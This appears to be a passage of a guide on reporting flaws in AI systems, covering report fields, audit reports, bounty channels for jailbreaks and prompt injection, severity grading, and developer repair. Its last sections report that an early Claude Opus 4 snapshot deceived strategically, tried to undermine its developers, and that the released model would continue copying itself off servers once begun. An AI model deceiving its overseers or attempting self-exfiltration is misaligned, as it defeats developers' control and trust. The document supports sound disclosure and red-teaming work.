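| Impact | What kind of harm could follow, and which team deals with that? | Required |
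| Policy | Which of our rules does this break? | Optional |
| Steps to reproduce | Can we make it happen ourselves? | Optional |
| Statistics | How often does it happen? | Optional |
| Session identifiers | Can we find these conversations in our logs? | Optional |
| Evidence files | Do the raw data support the claim? | Optional |
| People affected | Who would suffer from it? | Optional |
| Location | Which country's law applies? | Optional |
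| Disclosure status | Is it public already, or about to be? | Optional |

A report with only the required fields gives a company enough to start on, but it doesn't prove a flaw. The fields that provide the proof (policy, reproduction and statistics) are all optional, although the 2025 template called for the first two in every report. The change reflects what Longpre and colleagues heard when they consulted 49 experts. People who report flaws warned that a long form would put reporters off, while recipients wanted more detail. The form's designers kept the required part small and show further questions only when earlier answers make them relevant. This is sensible for an ordinary user who finds a flaw by accident, but a professional tester should treat the policy, reproduction and statistics fields as compulsory.

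A model's name is rarely enough to identify the system. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they also need to know the version and how the reporter accessed it. Claude, for example, comes in several versions and modes, and people use it through Anthropic's website, the API and other companies' products. If a flaw appears in only one of those companies' products, that company may be the one that needs to fix it. Reporters who don't know the version can select "unknown", which is better than guessing.

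The form has separate ratings for a flaw's severity to one person and to society. Academics had pointed out that some problems, such as a model's tendency to flatter users, may look trivial in one conversation but become serious across millions. Another optional field is for the flaw's causes. Outsiders usually can't tell whether a behaviour comes from the training data or a hidden instruction, so they should leave it blank or label their answer as a guess.

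Recipients regard disclosure status as critical for setting priorities, because a flaw that is already on social media needs attention sooner. Whether reporters must identify themselves is less settled. The FLARE-AI paper lists a reporter identifier among the required fields but elsewhere makes contact details optional, to allow anonymous reports. Anonymous testers can't answer follow-up questions, so their reports need to be more complete than others.

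If a reporter answers that a flaw involves child sexual abuse material, real or synthetic, the form blocks submission and shows guidance on which authorities to contact. Possessing or sending such evidence may be a crime.

The finished report is in JSON, a text format in which every item has a label that software can read, or in JSON-LD, which adds links between items, such as a model and its developer. A company's software can then sort incoming reports by product or severity without anyone retyping them. Automatic delivery to several organisations is still at an early stage. The format does not show whether a report is true.

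### A completed report

The specimen below reports the language flaw. The developer, the model and the test are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Reporter | Language testing group at a public library; email address supplied |
| System | Assistant 3.2, version dated 14 September 2026, through the API; no system prompt, default temperature, web search off |
| Timestamp | 200 runs on 5 and 6 October 2026; exact times in the attached file |
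| Classification | No known harm; no apparent use to an attacker |
| Description | The assistant answered 14 of 200 Portuguese questions in English. We expected answers in Portuguese, with exceptions in no more than 2% of replies. |
| Impact | Poorer service for people who don't read English; low severity for one person and for society |
| Policy | Product documentation, "Languages": the assistant replies in the language of the question, with exceptions in no more than 2% of replies in any supported language |
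| Steps to reproduce | Send each question in the attached file once, in a new conversation, with the settings above. |
| Scoring rule | A reply fails if most of its sentences are not in Portuguese. Names and quoted titles don't count. Two readers marked every reply separately and disagreed on three; a third reader decided those. |
| Statistics | 14 failures in 200 runs (7%); 95% Wilson interval 4.2% to 11.4%; one run per question |
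| Session identifiers | In the attached file, for all 200 runs |
| Evidence files | One spreadsheet with every question, full reply and mark, including the 186 passes |
| People affected | Portuguese speakers |
| Location | Portugal |
| Limits | We did not test other languages, the mobile app or long conversations. We don't know the cause. |
| Disclosure status | Not public; sent only to the developer; we would like to agree on a publication date |

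The fields listed above don't cover the scoring rule or the limits, so the tester would put them in the description or an attachment. Both are worth including. An engineer who scores replies by a different rule may get a different count, such as 9 or 20 failures, and conclude that the report is careless.

The description gives the count and the expected behaviour, and leaves out motives. The shorter, more striking claim "The assistant ignores Portuguese speakers" is false in 93% of cases, and a reader who notices the exaggeration will trust the rest of the report less.

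### How an audit report differs

A flaw report makes one claim to engineers who may have to act on it within days, while an audit report supports a judgement about a whole system or a company's conduct. The audit report's readers may include executives, regulators and customers who will never see the raw data. It can run to dozens of pages, most of which explain how far to trust the conclusions.

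Suppose the same developer hires an auditor to check its language promise in all 40 supported languages. The auditor starts the report with the scope, listing the versions, languages and products tested, the dates of the tests, and everything left out. The products are listed because an audit of the API doesn't show that the mobile app keeps the promise.

The evidence comes next, arranged by conclusion, with a clear label on any figure that comes from the developer.

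The auditor then has to say how confident the reader can be in the results. With 40 languages and a 95% interval for each, about two intervals will miss the true rate by chance, so a single suspicious language is weaker evidence of a flaw in this audit than in a separate flaw report. The auditor can widen all the intervals to allow for the number of comparisons, as Arawjo's software does when it compares several models, or run a new test on each language that looks bad. Confidence also depends on access, so the auditor states what the team could see.

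An audit report needs a separate section on the limits of the testing, including any requests that the developer refused. Audits often conclude that something is absent, and limits matter more for those conclusions than for a flaw report, because a finding of "no serious problems" depends on how thorough the search was, while recorded failures remain valid whatever else the tester missed.

The report ends with recommendations in order of importance. OpenAI received 17 recommendations from METR about its tests of gpt-oss-120b, and without an order, a company given a list that long may start with whatever is easiest. In the language audit, fixes for the languages with the most users and the highest failure rates would come first. A correction to the documentation might come second, followed by routine tests before each release. Each recommendation should include a result that would show it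 had worked.

Auditors should send a separate report for each serious flaw as soon as they have proved it, even if it will also appear in the full audit. Engineers can't easily work from one page of a long audit, and the developer shouldn't have to wait for the whole audit before it starts repairs. For example, if auditors are testing a model in 40 languages and prove a flaw in Portuguese, the developer should be able to fix it before they finish testing the other 39.

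### Common defects and how recipients notice them

An experienced recipient can find most of the following defects in a few minutes, usually by opening the evidence file before reading the argument.

| Defect | How the recipient notices |
|---|---|
| The tester kept only the failures | The file contains no passes, or the company's logs show far more runs than the report counts |
| The behaviour breaks no policy | The report cites no document, or the documented failure rate already covers the result |
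| The report mixes versions | The timestamps fall on both sides of an update, or two fields name different models |
| The tester counted repeats as independent runs | The file has 200 rows but only 20 different prompts |
| The prompt invites the failure | The question contains an instruction such as "explain in English" |
| Nobody checked the judge model | There are no human labels, and some of the marked failures are correct replies |
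| The figures don't match the data | A recount gives a different total |
| The conclusion is too broad | The title refers to all languages, while the data cover one |
| The flaw is invented | The report refers to features or files that don't exist, and the reporter can't answer a specific question about them |

Even careful people make some of these mistakes. The FLARE-AI paper includes a sample report on how outsiders recovered part of a commercial model's weights. The report names GPT-3.5-Turbo as the affected system, but the weight matrices it describes come from two other models, ada and babbage. A recipient would have to ask which models were affected. Weak statistics are also widespread among professionals. Arawjo cites a review of more than 400 published benchmark papers, only 16% of which reported any statistics.

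Language models can write convincing reports of flaws that don't exist, and these reports have become a burden. *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026) cites curl, a widely used program for transferring data, whose bounty programme closed in January 2026 to stop them. Because polished writing is no evidence of a real flaw, recipients do better to check whether the raw data exist and whether the reporter can explain them.

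Recipients can also be too quick to dismiss a report. A short, badly written message from an ordinary user may describe a real problem, and asking for the version and the exact prompt takes little effort. A brief check can also miss a real problem. If an assistant fails on 7% of Portuguese questions, an engineer who tries ten of them at random has a 48% chance of seeing no failures.

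## Choosing where to send the report

Large AI developers often have two or three reporting channels, each for different kinds of flaws. Coordinators, incident databases and government agencies also take reports. A tester who chooses the wrong one may find out weeks later that the flaw was out of scope, or may sign away the right to warn anyone else. While designing FLARE-AI, Longpre and colleagues found that many AI researchers didn't know about the channels at OpenAI and Anthropic, or couldn't tell which one applied to their flaw.

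### What each channel accepts

In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, testers Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) describe what happened when they tried several of these channels. The table draws on their account, the companies' rules and the FLARE-AI survey of 12 reporting systems.

| Channel | Who may use it | What it accepts | What it forbids or leaves out | Who learns of the flaw |
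|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback button | Any user | A single bad answer | Google's has no room to describe a method | The developer |
| Safety inbox | Anyone | Jailbreaks and other model behaviour | No promise of payment | The developer's safety staff |
| Security programme | Anyone who accepts its rules | Flaws in code, accounts and infrastructure | Usually jailbreaks and false or harmful answers | The developer; the public later, if the developer agrees |
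| OpenAI's public safety bounty | Researchers who sign up | Hijacked agents, leaked company information, evasion of account controls | Jailbreaks | OpenAI's safety and security teams |
| Private biology bounty | Accepted applicants | Universal jailbreaks on set questions | Telling outsiders without consent | The developer |
| Anthropic's cyber jailbreak programme | Anyone | Cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 | Publishing before the timing is settled | Anthropic and any developer the tester tells |
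| Coordinator (CERT/CC) | Anyone, anonymously if they wish | Security vulnerabilities in any system | Flaws unrelated to security | Affected vendors, then the public |
| Incident database | Anyone | Harm that has happened; often hazards too | Unsuitable for secrets | Everyone |
| Government agency (CISA, the US cybersecurity agency) | Mainly organisations | Cybersecurity incidents | Flaws that have caused no incident | The agency and bodies it works with |

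The 12 systems in the survey differ widely. Three accept anonymous reports, nine offer a way to publish reports, and eight have a process for sharing them with other organisations. OpenAI's form on the bounty platform Bugcrowd has 7 fields, while the form run by MITRE, a US research organisation, has 53. The counts of systems are based on stated processes, so a company counted as sharing reports may share very few.

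These channels are a poor fit for the flaws that ordinary users are most likely to meet, such as the Swahili painkiller error. Anthropic's security bounty rules, dated 7 May 2026, exclude hallucinations, jailbreaks and harmful content, and give an email address for safety problems. OpenAI has a web form for content that breaks its policies. CERT/CC handles security vulnerabilities, which don't include dosing errors. That leaves the tester with an inbox or a web form, where developers promise less than they do in a security programme. For example, Anthropic promises to acknowledge vulnerability reports within three business days, but its rules don't extend this to the inbox for model behaviour.

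In March, OpenAI (2026) launched a public Safety Bug Bounty that is broader than a security programme. OpenAI also considers, case by case, flaws that lead directly to user harm and have a discrete fix. The Swahili error meets the first condition but perhaps not the second. Choosing the wrong one of OpenAI's safety and security bounties does little harm, because the two teams pass reports to each other.

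The forum post *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* argues that OpenAI's 50% success-rate threshold for agent hijacking is far too strict for flaws that can do serious damage at lower rates. It also quotes a more lenient passage from the programme's rules, which accept "partial or probabilistic exploits" if the impact is high and the tester can show that the result wasn't a fluke. A tester whose attack works 30% of the time could cite that passage and include statistics showing that the result is reliable.

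Some bounty programs cover several companies' models. Mozilla's 0DIN lists models from Google, Meta, IBM and others, and limits which reports it accepts differently for each. It doesn't accept jailbreaks about illicit substances for Claude for Chrome, and for IBM's Granite it also excludes copyright violations.

### The biology bounties and the open cyber programme

OpenAI and Anthropic pay the most for universal jailbreaks that extract dangerous biological information. Both companies' programmes take applications all year, but neither accepts everyone. Anthropic also has an unpaid programme for cyber jailbreaks, which get a model to help attack computer systems.

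| | OpenAI Bio Bounty Program | Anthropic Model Safety Bug Bounty | Anthropic cyber jailbreak programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | Application; existing ChatGPT account | Application; HackerOne account | Open to anyone |
| Target | Universal jailbreaks that defeat a set biosafety challenge | Universal jailbreaks that answer set questions on biological threats | Cyber jailbreaks |
| Model | GPT-5.6 only, after 27 July 2026 | Anthropic's most advanced model with its current filters | Claude Fable 5 |
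| Highest payment | $50,000 | $35,000 | None |
| Nondisclosure agreement | Yes | Yes | No |
| Warning other developers | No exception stated | Only with Anthropic's consent | Allowed |
| Publication | No exception stated | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a repair | Allowed once the timing is settled with Anthropic |

OpenAI (2026) announced its current terms on 9 July, when it doubled the reward and made the programme permanent. It may give smaller awards for partial success. The models in scope will change, so participants should check the list before they start. The July announcement mentions a nondisclosure agreement but doesn't give its wording. Under the previous version, the agreement covered all prompts, completions, findings and communications (OpenAI, *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, 2026).

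Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (16 March 2026) gives participants free access to a model with the live filters. They may disclose that the programme exists and that they take part in it, but not the questions, details of the filters, information about the models or the names of other participants. Anthropic may use, share or publish whatever they submit, indefinitely.

This report takes the terms of the cyber programme from Barton-Cooper and Gleave. Anthropic confirms in its announcement that researchers can submit potential cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 through HackerOne. Testers should still read the rules on HackerOne before submitting, especially for a newer model.

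Secrecy clearly makes sense while a jailbreak still works, but it is harder to defend after the developer has fixed the flaw, because it keeps the public from learning that the safeguards failed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that a confidentiality agreement should cover harmful outputs and full prompts. They want testers to be able to describe the work in general terms after a fix or an agreed period, and to warn governments and other affected developers.

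They also argue that Anthropic's cyber programme is open and its biology programme closed more because of outside pressure than because of the severity of the risk. The US government reportedly suspended access to Fable 5 within days of its launch because of its cyber abilities, which gave Anthropic a strong reason to show it could handle reports. This is plausible, but the subjects also differ. Software vendors can patch a vulnerability after someone publishes it, whereas dangerous biological instructions remain dangerous after publication.

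According to the same article, a researcher who isn't in a bounty program has nowhere safe to report a jailbreak that gets a model to help with biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. That leaves out Anthropic's email address for reporting jailbreaks, although an ordinary inbox is a poor place to send the details of such a jailbreak.

### What Google, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude

Google's AI bounty, which offers up to $20,000, excludes jailbreaks, prompt injections (hostile text that redirects a model) and alignment issues, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. The FLARE-AI survey gives a slightly different account, in which Google defines four kinds of prompt attack and accepts three. A tester with a prompt attack should therefore check Google's definitions before reporting it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Bug Bounties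 for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025) had already recorded the exclusion of jailbreaks.

Meta wants reports of privacy or security problems in its language models, such as ways to extract training data. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say Meta explicitly excludes jailbreaks and content issues. Even reports within scope often earn nothing. Meta's *Looking back at our bug bounty program in 2024* (2025) counts nearly 10,000 reports across all Meta products in 2024, nearly 600 of which earned an award.

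SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, excludes model behaviour from its bug bounty. An xAI contact file lists a safety inbox for jailbreaks and prompt injections, and HackerOne for product security issues. When Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to that inbox in October 2025, he received only an automated reply.

Google excludes jailbreaks because it considers a reward programme the wrong tool for a problem whose repair "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", and it prefers to receive reports of them through its products. An earlier Google post, *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, adds that when staff can't reproduce an answer, they don't know whether the report is mistaken or the behaviour appears once in a hundred tries.

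Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks given a few examples, so a single report can lead to a quick fix. They also tried the reporting tools in Google's products. The thumbs-down button gave no receipt and no way to track the report. The form for legal complaints carried a warning that submitting it did not guarantee any action. Neither let them explain how the jailbreak worked, which engineers would need to know.

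Gleave and Barton-Cooper are testers, and would benefit from more open and better-paid reporting channels. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers and governments, and Barton-Cooper has found universal jailbreaks in several families of models. Anyone can check their account of Google's buttons, but their claim about quick repairs is harder to assess. Research by one of the two found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models. That makes reporting more urgent, but it also gives Google some reason to doubt that rewarding jailbreaks one at a time would solve the problem.

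OpenAI's record is evidence against excluding jailbreaks altogether. In 2024 OpenAI gave much the same reason as Google for excluding them, saying on its Bugcrowd page that model safety issues weren't discrete bugs it could fix directly. It still excludes most jailbreaks from its public bounty, but it now pays $50,000 for the biological ones it considers most dangerous. Google's reason also applies only to rewards, so Google could still acknowledge reports through a private inbox without deciding how long repairs should take.

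### Who decides how serious a flaw is

The grade a developer gives a flaw affects how much the tester is paid and how soon engineers work on it. Anthropic's biology bounty pays more when the model's dangerous answers were more detailed and accurate. Engineers with many open reports tend to start with the highest-graded ones.

The company that pays for a report usually also grades the severity of the flaw. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that testers often can't see the rubric, and that a flaw one developer rates as most serious may barely interest another. Developers also like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing, which gives them a motive to give flaws low grades. Gleave reports that developers dispute severity even with an established organisation like his.

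Under one proposal, developers would publish their grading rubrics and let testers appeal to an independent expert. If a company overruled the expert, its leadership would have to sign off, and the decision would count in published totals. Developers have a bias toward low grades and testers toward high ones, which bring them money and attention, so an independent grader would help both sides. Publishing the rubric is harder in biology, where a precise description of the most dangerous answers could help an attacker.

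Anthropic has published an early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) framework, a shared scale that scores a jailbreak on four axes. According to Quartz (2026), Amazon, Microsoft and Google are among the companies working on it.

| Axis | Question | High score | Low score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have? | Expert-level output, or much faster work for experts | Nothing that existing tools don't provide |
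| Breadth | How many different targets or tasks does it work on? | Many kinds of attack | A single vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort and skill turns the technique into a working attack? | The model does most of the work | The attacker needs advanced skill with language models |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain the technique? | It is already public | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential |

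The sum of the scores gives a provisional level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Otherwise, graders may raise the provisional level but never lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak can't be fixed soon or has produced something exceptionally dangerous, such as a new critical vulnerability in widely used software.

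Anthropic illustrates the first axis with Log4Shell, a severe software vulnerability that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell today would be graded CJS-0, since every scanner detects it. The same jailbreak in December 2021 would have received a much higher grade, because the example assumes that no other tool could find it then. Google (2023) similarly ruled out reports of harmful uses already possible with other tools.

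This approach suits decisions about urgency better than decisions about reward. A tester can lower a technique's discoverability score by keeping it confidential, and raises the score by posting it online. This has no financial effect in the cyber programme, which pays nothing, but a bounty that copied the scale would need to correct for it. The framework also doesn't settle the objection to self-grading, because the developer can still choose the score on each axis, even though it can't mark down the total afterwards.

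### Flaws that several companies share

When a flaw is transferable, meaning it also affects other developers' models, Zhu and colleagues say that a responsible researcher might want to notify a dozen organisations, which could mean a day or more of filling in forms. Each company requires different information and has its own rules about whom else the researcher may tell.

Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* asks anyone who finds a vulnerability in several AI services to report it separately to each company. In its security bounty rules, Anthropic promises never to restrict reports about similar vulnerabilities in other organisations' services, but a researcher needs Anthropic's written confirmation before telling anyone else about the flaw in its systems. A tester can follow both rules by reproducing the flaw in the second company's product and describing only that product in the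 second report.

The biology bounties are more restrictive. A jailbreak found in one company's programme may also work on a second company's model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave consider it legally unclear whether a participant may report it to the second company, so it is safest to ask before signing.

Longpre and colleagues designed FLARE-AI to reduce this work. The reporter fills in one form and names the affected systems. FLARE-AI then suggests recipients: the developers of those systems, CERT/CC for security vulnerabilities, and incident databases for harm that has already occurred. It can convert the report into formats that some recipients use. The reporter decides who receives the report, and FLARE-AI is meant to send it by email or directly to the recipient's software.

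At its launch on 1 July 2026, the demonstration delivered reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. For the others, it produced a list of recipients and a file that the reporter had to send. Barton-Cooper and Gleave later described the tool as feeding reports directly into CERT/CC's process, but a tester should still ask each recipient to confirm that the report arrived. The website's list of 15 reporting systems, sortable by the flaws they accept, is useful even without automatic delivery.

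### A clearinghouse, and sharing between developers

FLARE-AI does not check whether a report is true or follow what happens to it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to do both for jailbreaks. It would accept reports all year from users and researchers after verifying their identities. Staff would grade each jailbreak against a common rubric, and outside specialists would check dangerous answers. The staff would notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo, and help the developers share fixes. Afterwards, the clearinghouse would help testers publish their findings and would pay them from developers' contributions. It would release figures on how common and severe jailbreaks were and how long each model's fixes took.

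CERT/CC has long done much of this work for software, which makes the proposal more credible. The main advantage over a company bounty is that no single developer could keep a finding secret indefinitely. Compulsory identity checks would deter some people, though, and CERT/CC accepts anonymous reports. The clearinghouse's collection of working jailbreaks would also need very strong security. Developers would fund the rewards and help write the rubric, so the clearinghouse would need protection from their influence, much as a fund for evaluators would. The proposal doesn't name an organisation to run the clearinghouse or explain how to make reluctant developers join.

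According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, the Frontier Model Forum has arranged an agreement for its members, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to share information with each other. They ask the Forum to publish how much its members use the agreement. Without such figures, a tester can't assume that telling one member will alert the others, let alone a company outside the Forum. Anyone who submits a report to Anthropic's security bounty allows the company to share details with third parties who need them to fix the flaw, which removes one obstacle to sharing.

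### Material that must not be forwarded

The choice of where to send a report matters most clearly for sexual images of children, including synthetic ones, because even a tester's evidence can be illegal. Of the 12 systems that Longpre and colleagues surveyed, only the AI Incident Database guides people on reporting such material, although Google separately directs researchers to its form for illegal content.

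A tester who encounters child sexual abuse material should stop testing and should not copy, upload or email it. Child-safety experts who advised on FLARE-AI recommended reporting it to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) or the UK's Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), whose instructions explain what to submit. They also proposed a separate report that would omit the images and prompts and record only which model was involved and that the risk had appeared. FLARE-AI is stricter and blocks all reports about this material, including those without images or prompts. A tester who wants to warn the developer should first ask the relevant authority or a lawyer what the warning may contain.

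If a jailbreak produces instructions for making weapons, the developer may need to see them, but hardly anyone else does. The first message should identify the model, version, time and general subject, state whether the jailbreak works across many questions, and ask for a named contact and a secure way to send the rest. If the developer keeps logs, a session identifier may let it find the conversation without receiving a copy. Barton-Cooper redacted the evidence about a chemical weapon in his report to xAI, a sensible precaution when a tester doesn't know who will read the report.

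FLARE-AI preselects likely recipients, which can include databases as well as developers. A tester reporting a weapons-related jailbreak should check the list and remove any recipient that doesn't need the details. The tester can send other affected developers the same short first message, then send each one the evidence about its own model once it provides a secure way to receive it.

### A decision procedure

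1. **Check whether the material is legal to hold and send.** If it may not be, contact the appropriate authority before anyone else.
2. **Look for urgency.** If people are being harmed or attackers are already using the flaw, contact the developer the same day. Don't wait for a bounty to accept an application.
3. **List everyone who could repair it.** This may include the company that built the model, the company that sells the product and other developers whose systems behave the same way.
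4. **Choose the narrowest channel that accepts the flaw.** A specialised programme is more likely to have staff who understand it. If none fits, use the safety inbox, and use a feedback button only when there is nothing better or the problem is a single bad answer.
5. **Read the confidentiality terms before signing or submitting.** Compare them with the list from step 3. If they would prevent a necessary warning, get written permission or give up the reward.
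6. **Bring in a coordinator for a security flaw** that affects many vendors, or when the vendor doesn't respond.
7. **Leave public databases until publication is safe,** unless the entry can describe the harm without helping anyone repeat it.
8. **Keep the receipt and a dated copy of the rules.** Ask for the grade and the reasons for it, since a dispute about severity is difficult without them.

The table applies these steps to five flaws.

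| Flaw | Send first to | Then consider | Avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot recommends unsafe painkiller doses in Swahili | The developer's safety inbox or content form | An incident database if someone has been harmed; other developers with the same flaw | Security bounties that exclude false answers |
| Text on a website hijacks a user's AI agent | The developer's security or safety bounty | CERT/CC if several companies' agents are vulnerable | Posting the text before a repair |
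| A universal biology jailbreak works on two companies' models | Both companies' safety contacts, without weapons detail | A biology bounty, if its terms allow a warning to the other company | Public databases and social media |
| A cyber jailbreak works on Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic's open programme | Separate reports to other affected developers | Publishing before agreeing on timing |
| An image model produces sexual images of a child | NCMEC, the IWF or the police | A written warning to the developer, after advice | Copies, screenshots and attachments |

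## Triage, repair and retest by the developer

A developer that receives a flaw report first has to work out whether the flaw is real, how much it matters and who can repair it, which security teams call triage. The developer then repairs the flaw and retests the system, and should tell the finder the result. Developers do most of this work out of public view, so the evidence comes largely from a few cases that companies or testers chose to describe.

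### From receipt to an owner

OpenAI's policy of 20 November (OpenAI, 2025) describes how it handles outside reports of security vulnerabilities. The company aims to acknowledge a report within three business days. Its security team then checks whether the vulnerability is real, judges its impact and severity, and may ask the reporter for more information. OpenAI promises updates only when it has something noteworthy to share, so weeks of silence don't necessarily mean it has dropped the report. The policy sets no deadline for repairs. Like most security programmes, it doesn't cover flaws in a model's behaviour, though the same steps would suit them.

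In the invented example, the library reported that Assistant 3.2 answered 14 of 200 Portuguese questions in English, although the developer had promised exceptions in no more than 2% of replies. If the developer sent an automatic acknowledgement, the library would learn only that its message had arrived. A better acknowledgement would include a reference number, a person to contact and a date for the next reply.

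An engineer then tries to reproduce the flaw, using the version, settings and scoring rule in the report. If the true failure rate is 7%, the engineer needs 42 fresh questions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. It is faster to look up the 14 original failures in the company's logs by their session identifiers. That would confirm that they happened, but only new runs can show that the flaw is still there.

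The developer then grades the flaw's severity, perhaps on a shared scale like the one Anthropic drafted for cyber jailbreaks. The language flaw would get a low grade.

Someone also has to be responsible for each flaw. The fault may lie in the model, a filter, the standing instructions or the software that connects them, and a large company may have a different team for each. Many of the reports at the 2024 DEF CON exercise were about how the vendor had connected its model to a filter. When nobody is responsible for a flaw like that, each team can reasonably assume another is dealing with it. It helps if the same person stays responsible until the retest is finished, since the team that made the repair may consider the matter closed too early.

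### Choosing a repair

| Repair | When it suits | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Filter on inputs or outputs | The flaw is urgent and the bad output is easy to recognise | The model keeps the tendency; the filter blocks legitimate requests |
| Retraining the model or a filter | The behaviour is widespread and follows no simple pattern | It takes longer and can change other behaviour |
| Product change | The fault lies in settings, accounts or connected tools | Other products built on the same model keep the flaw |
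| Documentation | The promise was wrong, or the use was never suitable | The behaviour stays the same, and many users won't read the change |
| Delayed release | Testers find a serious flaw before launch | The delay achieves little unless another repair follows |

Assistant 3.2's developer could add a filter that detects replies in the wrong language and asks the model to try again. It could also retrain the model on more Portuguese. The easiest repair would be to change the documented failure rate from 2% to 10%, which would make the documentation accurate but wouldn't help people who can't read English. The finder should therefore ask which repair the developer made, as well as whether it has closed the report.

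Filters that block harmful requests can also hinder ordinary users. OpenAI says its safeguards against cyberattacks in GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models, but acknowledges that they can create friction for people with harmless requests. To judge how accurate a filter is, the developer has to count how many of the requests it blocks are legitimate.

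A narrow patch can leave similar flaws open. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the company repaired its Constitutional Classifiers, the filters it uses to detect and block jailbreaks, after government testers found flaws in them. Anthropic patched one group of weaknesses. When the testers produced a sophisticated universal jailbreak, it restructured the safeguards instead, because it judged that a patch for that jailbreak alone would leave the underlying weakness in place.

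### How fast developers repaired what governments found

OpenAI patched the ChatGPT Agent weaknesses of July 2025 within one business day, the quickest repair on record in these collaborations. CAISI had attacked the released product, so users were exposed and OpenAI had good reason to hurry. A working demonstration of the attack probably helped, because engineers could rerun it after the patch. OpenAI's account doesn't mention a retest by CAISI.

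The biological safeguards took much longer. UK AISI began testing them in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. UK AISI and OpenAI met about once a week. UK AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and UK AISI attacked it again. OpenAI triaged more than a dozen detailed reports. It repaired some flaws by changing the product, including settings that had let harmful content pass without triggering moderation, and others by changing how it enforced its policies. In some cases, it retrained the classifiers that screen for harmful content. It also used a set of UK AISI's universal jailbreaks to measure whether its monitoring had improved.

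OpenAI gives no repair time for any single report from UK AISI, so the one-day figure may not be typical. It does report that, in UK AISI's view, the safeguards became substantially stronger, and by the end a universal jailbreak required sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags during its development. OpenAI infers that its monitoring would probably catch a real attacker at that stage and lead to a ban. This is plausible, but the testing did not confirm it, because OpenAI had switched off account bans for UK AISI.

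Anthropic gave CAISI and UK AISI several versions of its classifiers and stayed in daily contact with them at critical times. The testers found vulnerabilities before and after release. Anthropic describes the resulting improvements but doesn't give repair times, the number of reports, or failure rates before and after the repairs.

NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, credits CAISI's research with concrete security improvements at both companies, and UK AISI welcomed the companies' accounts of this work. Both institutes refer readers to those accounts for details. There is therefore fairly good evidence that outside reports led to repairs, but what is known about how well the repairs worked comes mostly from the companies that made them.

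Practical problems can prevent a retest, as happened with GPT-5.5 in 2026. OpenAI (2026) said the model had its strongest safeguards to date. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, UK AISI found a universal jailbreak that drew prohibited content from the model for every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept UK AISI from verifying the final version. The update may have worked, but without a retest outsiders have only OpenAI's word for it, as they do for the repairs that followed its 2026 pilot with embedded evaluators.

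### Advice not to release a model

Apollo Research tested an early snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 for sabotage and deception. It found that the snapshot deceived strategically more than any other leading model it had studied, sometimes kept up the deception when questioned, and tried several times to undermine its developers' intentions. Apollo thought those attempts would probably have failed in practice and that the snapshot wasn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, but still advised Anthropic not to deploy it publicly or internally. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* reported the advice on 23 May 2025, and Apollo Research's *More capable models are better at in-context scheming* later published parts of two transcripts.

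Anthropic included Apollo's summary in the model's system card, with its own response. It accepted most of the finding and said its staff had seen similar behaviour. It attributed the behaviour largely to the tested snapshot's tendency to follow harmful instructions in a system prompt, a problem it had not yet mitigated. Anthropic also objected that most of the tests included an instruction to pursue a goal "at any cost", that none used an ordinary assistant's instructions, and that details such as made-up company names made the real level of risk uncertain. Even so, it called the increase in this behaviour over an earlier model highly concerning.

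The objections are reasonable, but they apply more to the test's realism than to the comparison between models. Artificial scenarios can exaggerate how often a model would deceive people in ordinary use. They are a weaker explanation for why this snapshot deceived more than other models Apollo had studied.

Anthropic released a later version. When it published the system card, it had no results from Apollo's tests on that final model. It believed the behaviour was now roughly in line with that of other models, based on similar scenarios of its own. A related flaw described in the same document is a reason to repeat the original tests. A model that believed it had already begun to copy itself out of Anthropic's servers would generally continue. Anthropic added specific measures against this very late in training, but the flaw was still largely present in the released model. The company relied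 on its security and on the model's general reluctance to start such an attempt.

Anthropic followed Apollo's advice at least to the extent of releasing a different version, but it would probably have changed the model anyway because of what its own staff had seen. Its response to Apollo doesn't address the advice against internal use. Publishing the advice was still valuable because readers could compare the warning with the company's answer and notice that the retest was missing.

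### Recording what the developer refuses

Apollo's report ended in one recommendation, but the review of OpenAI's malicious-retraining tests on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, produced many. The three reviewers were METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang. Few outsiders have the infrastructure to run these experiments, so OpenAI thought a review would be more productive than asking the reviewers to repeat them.

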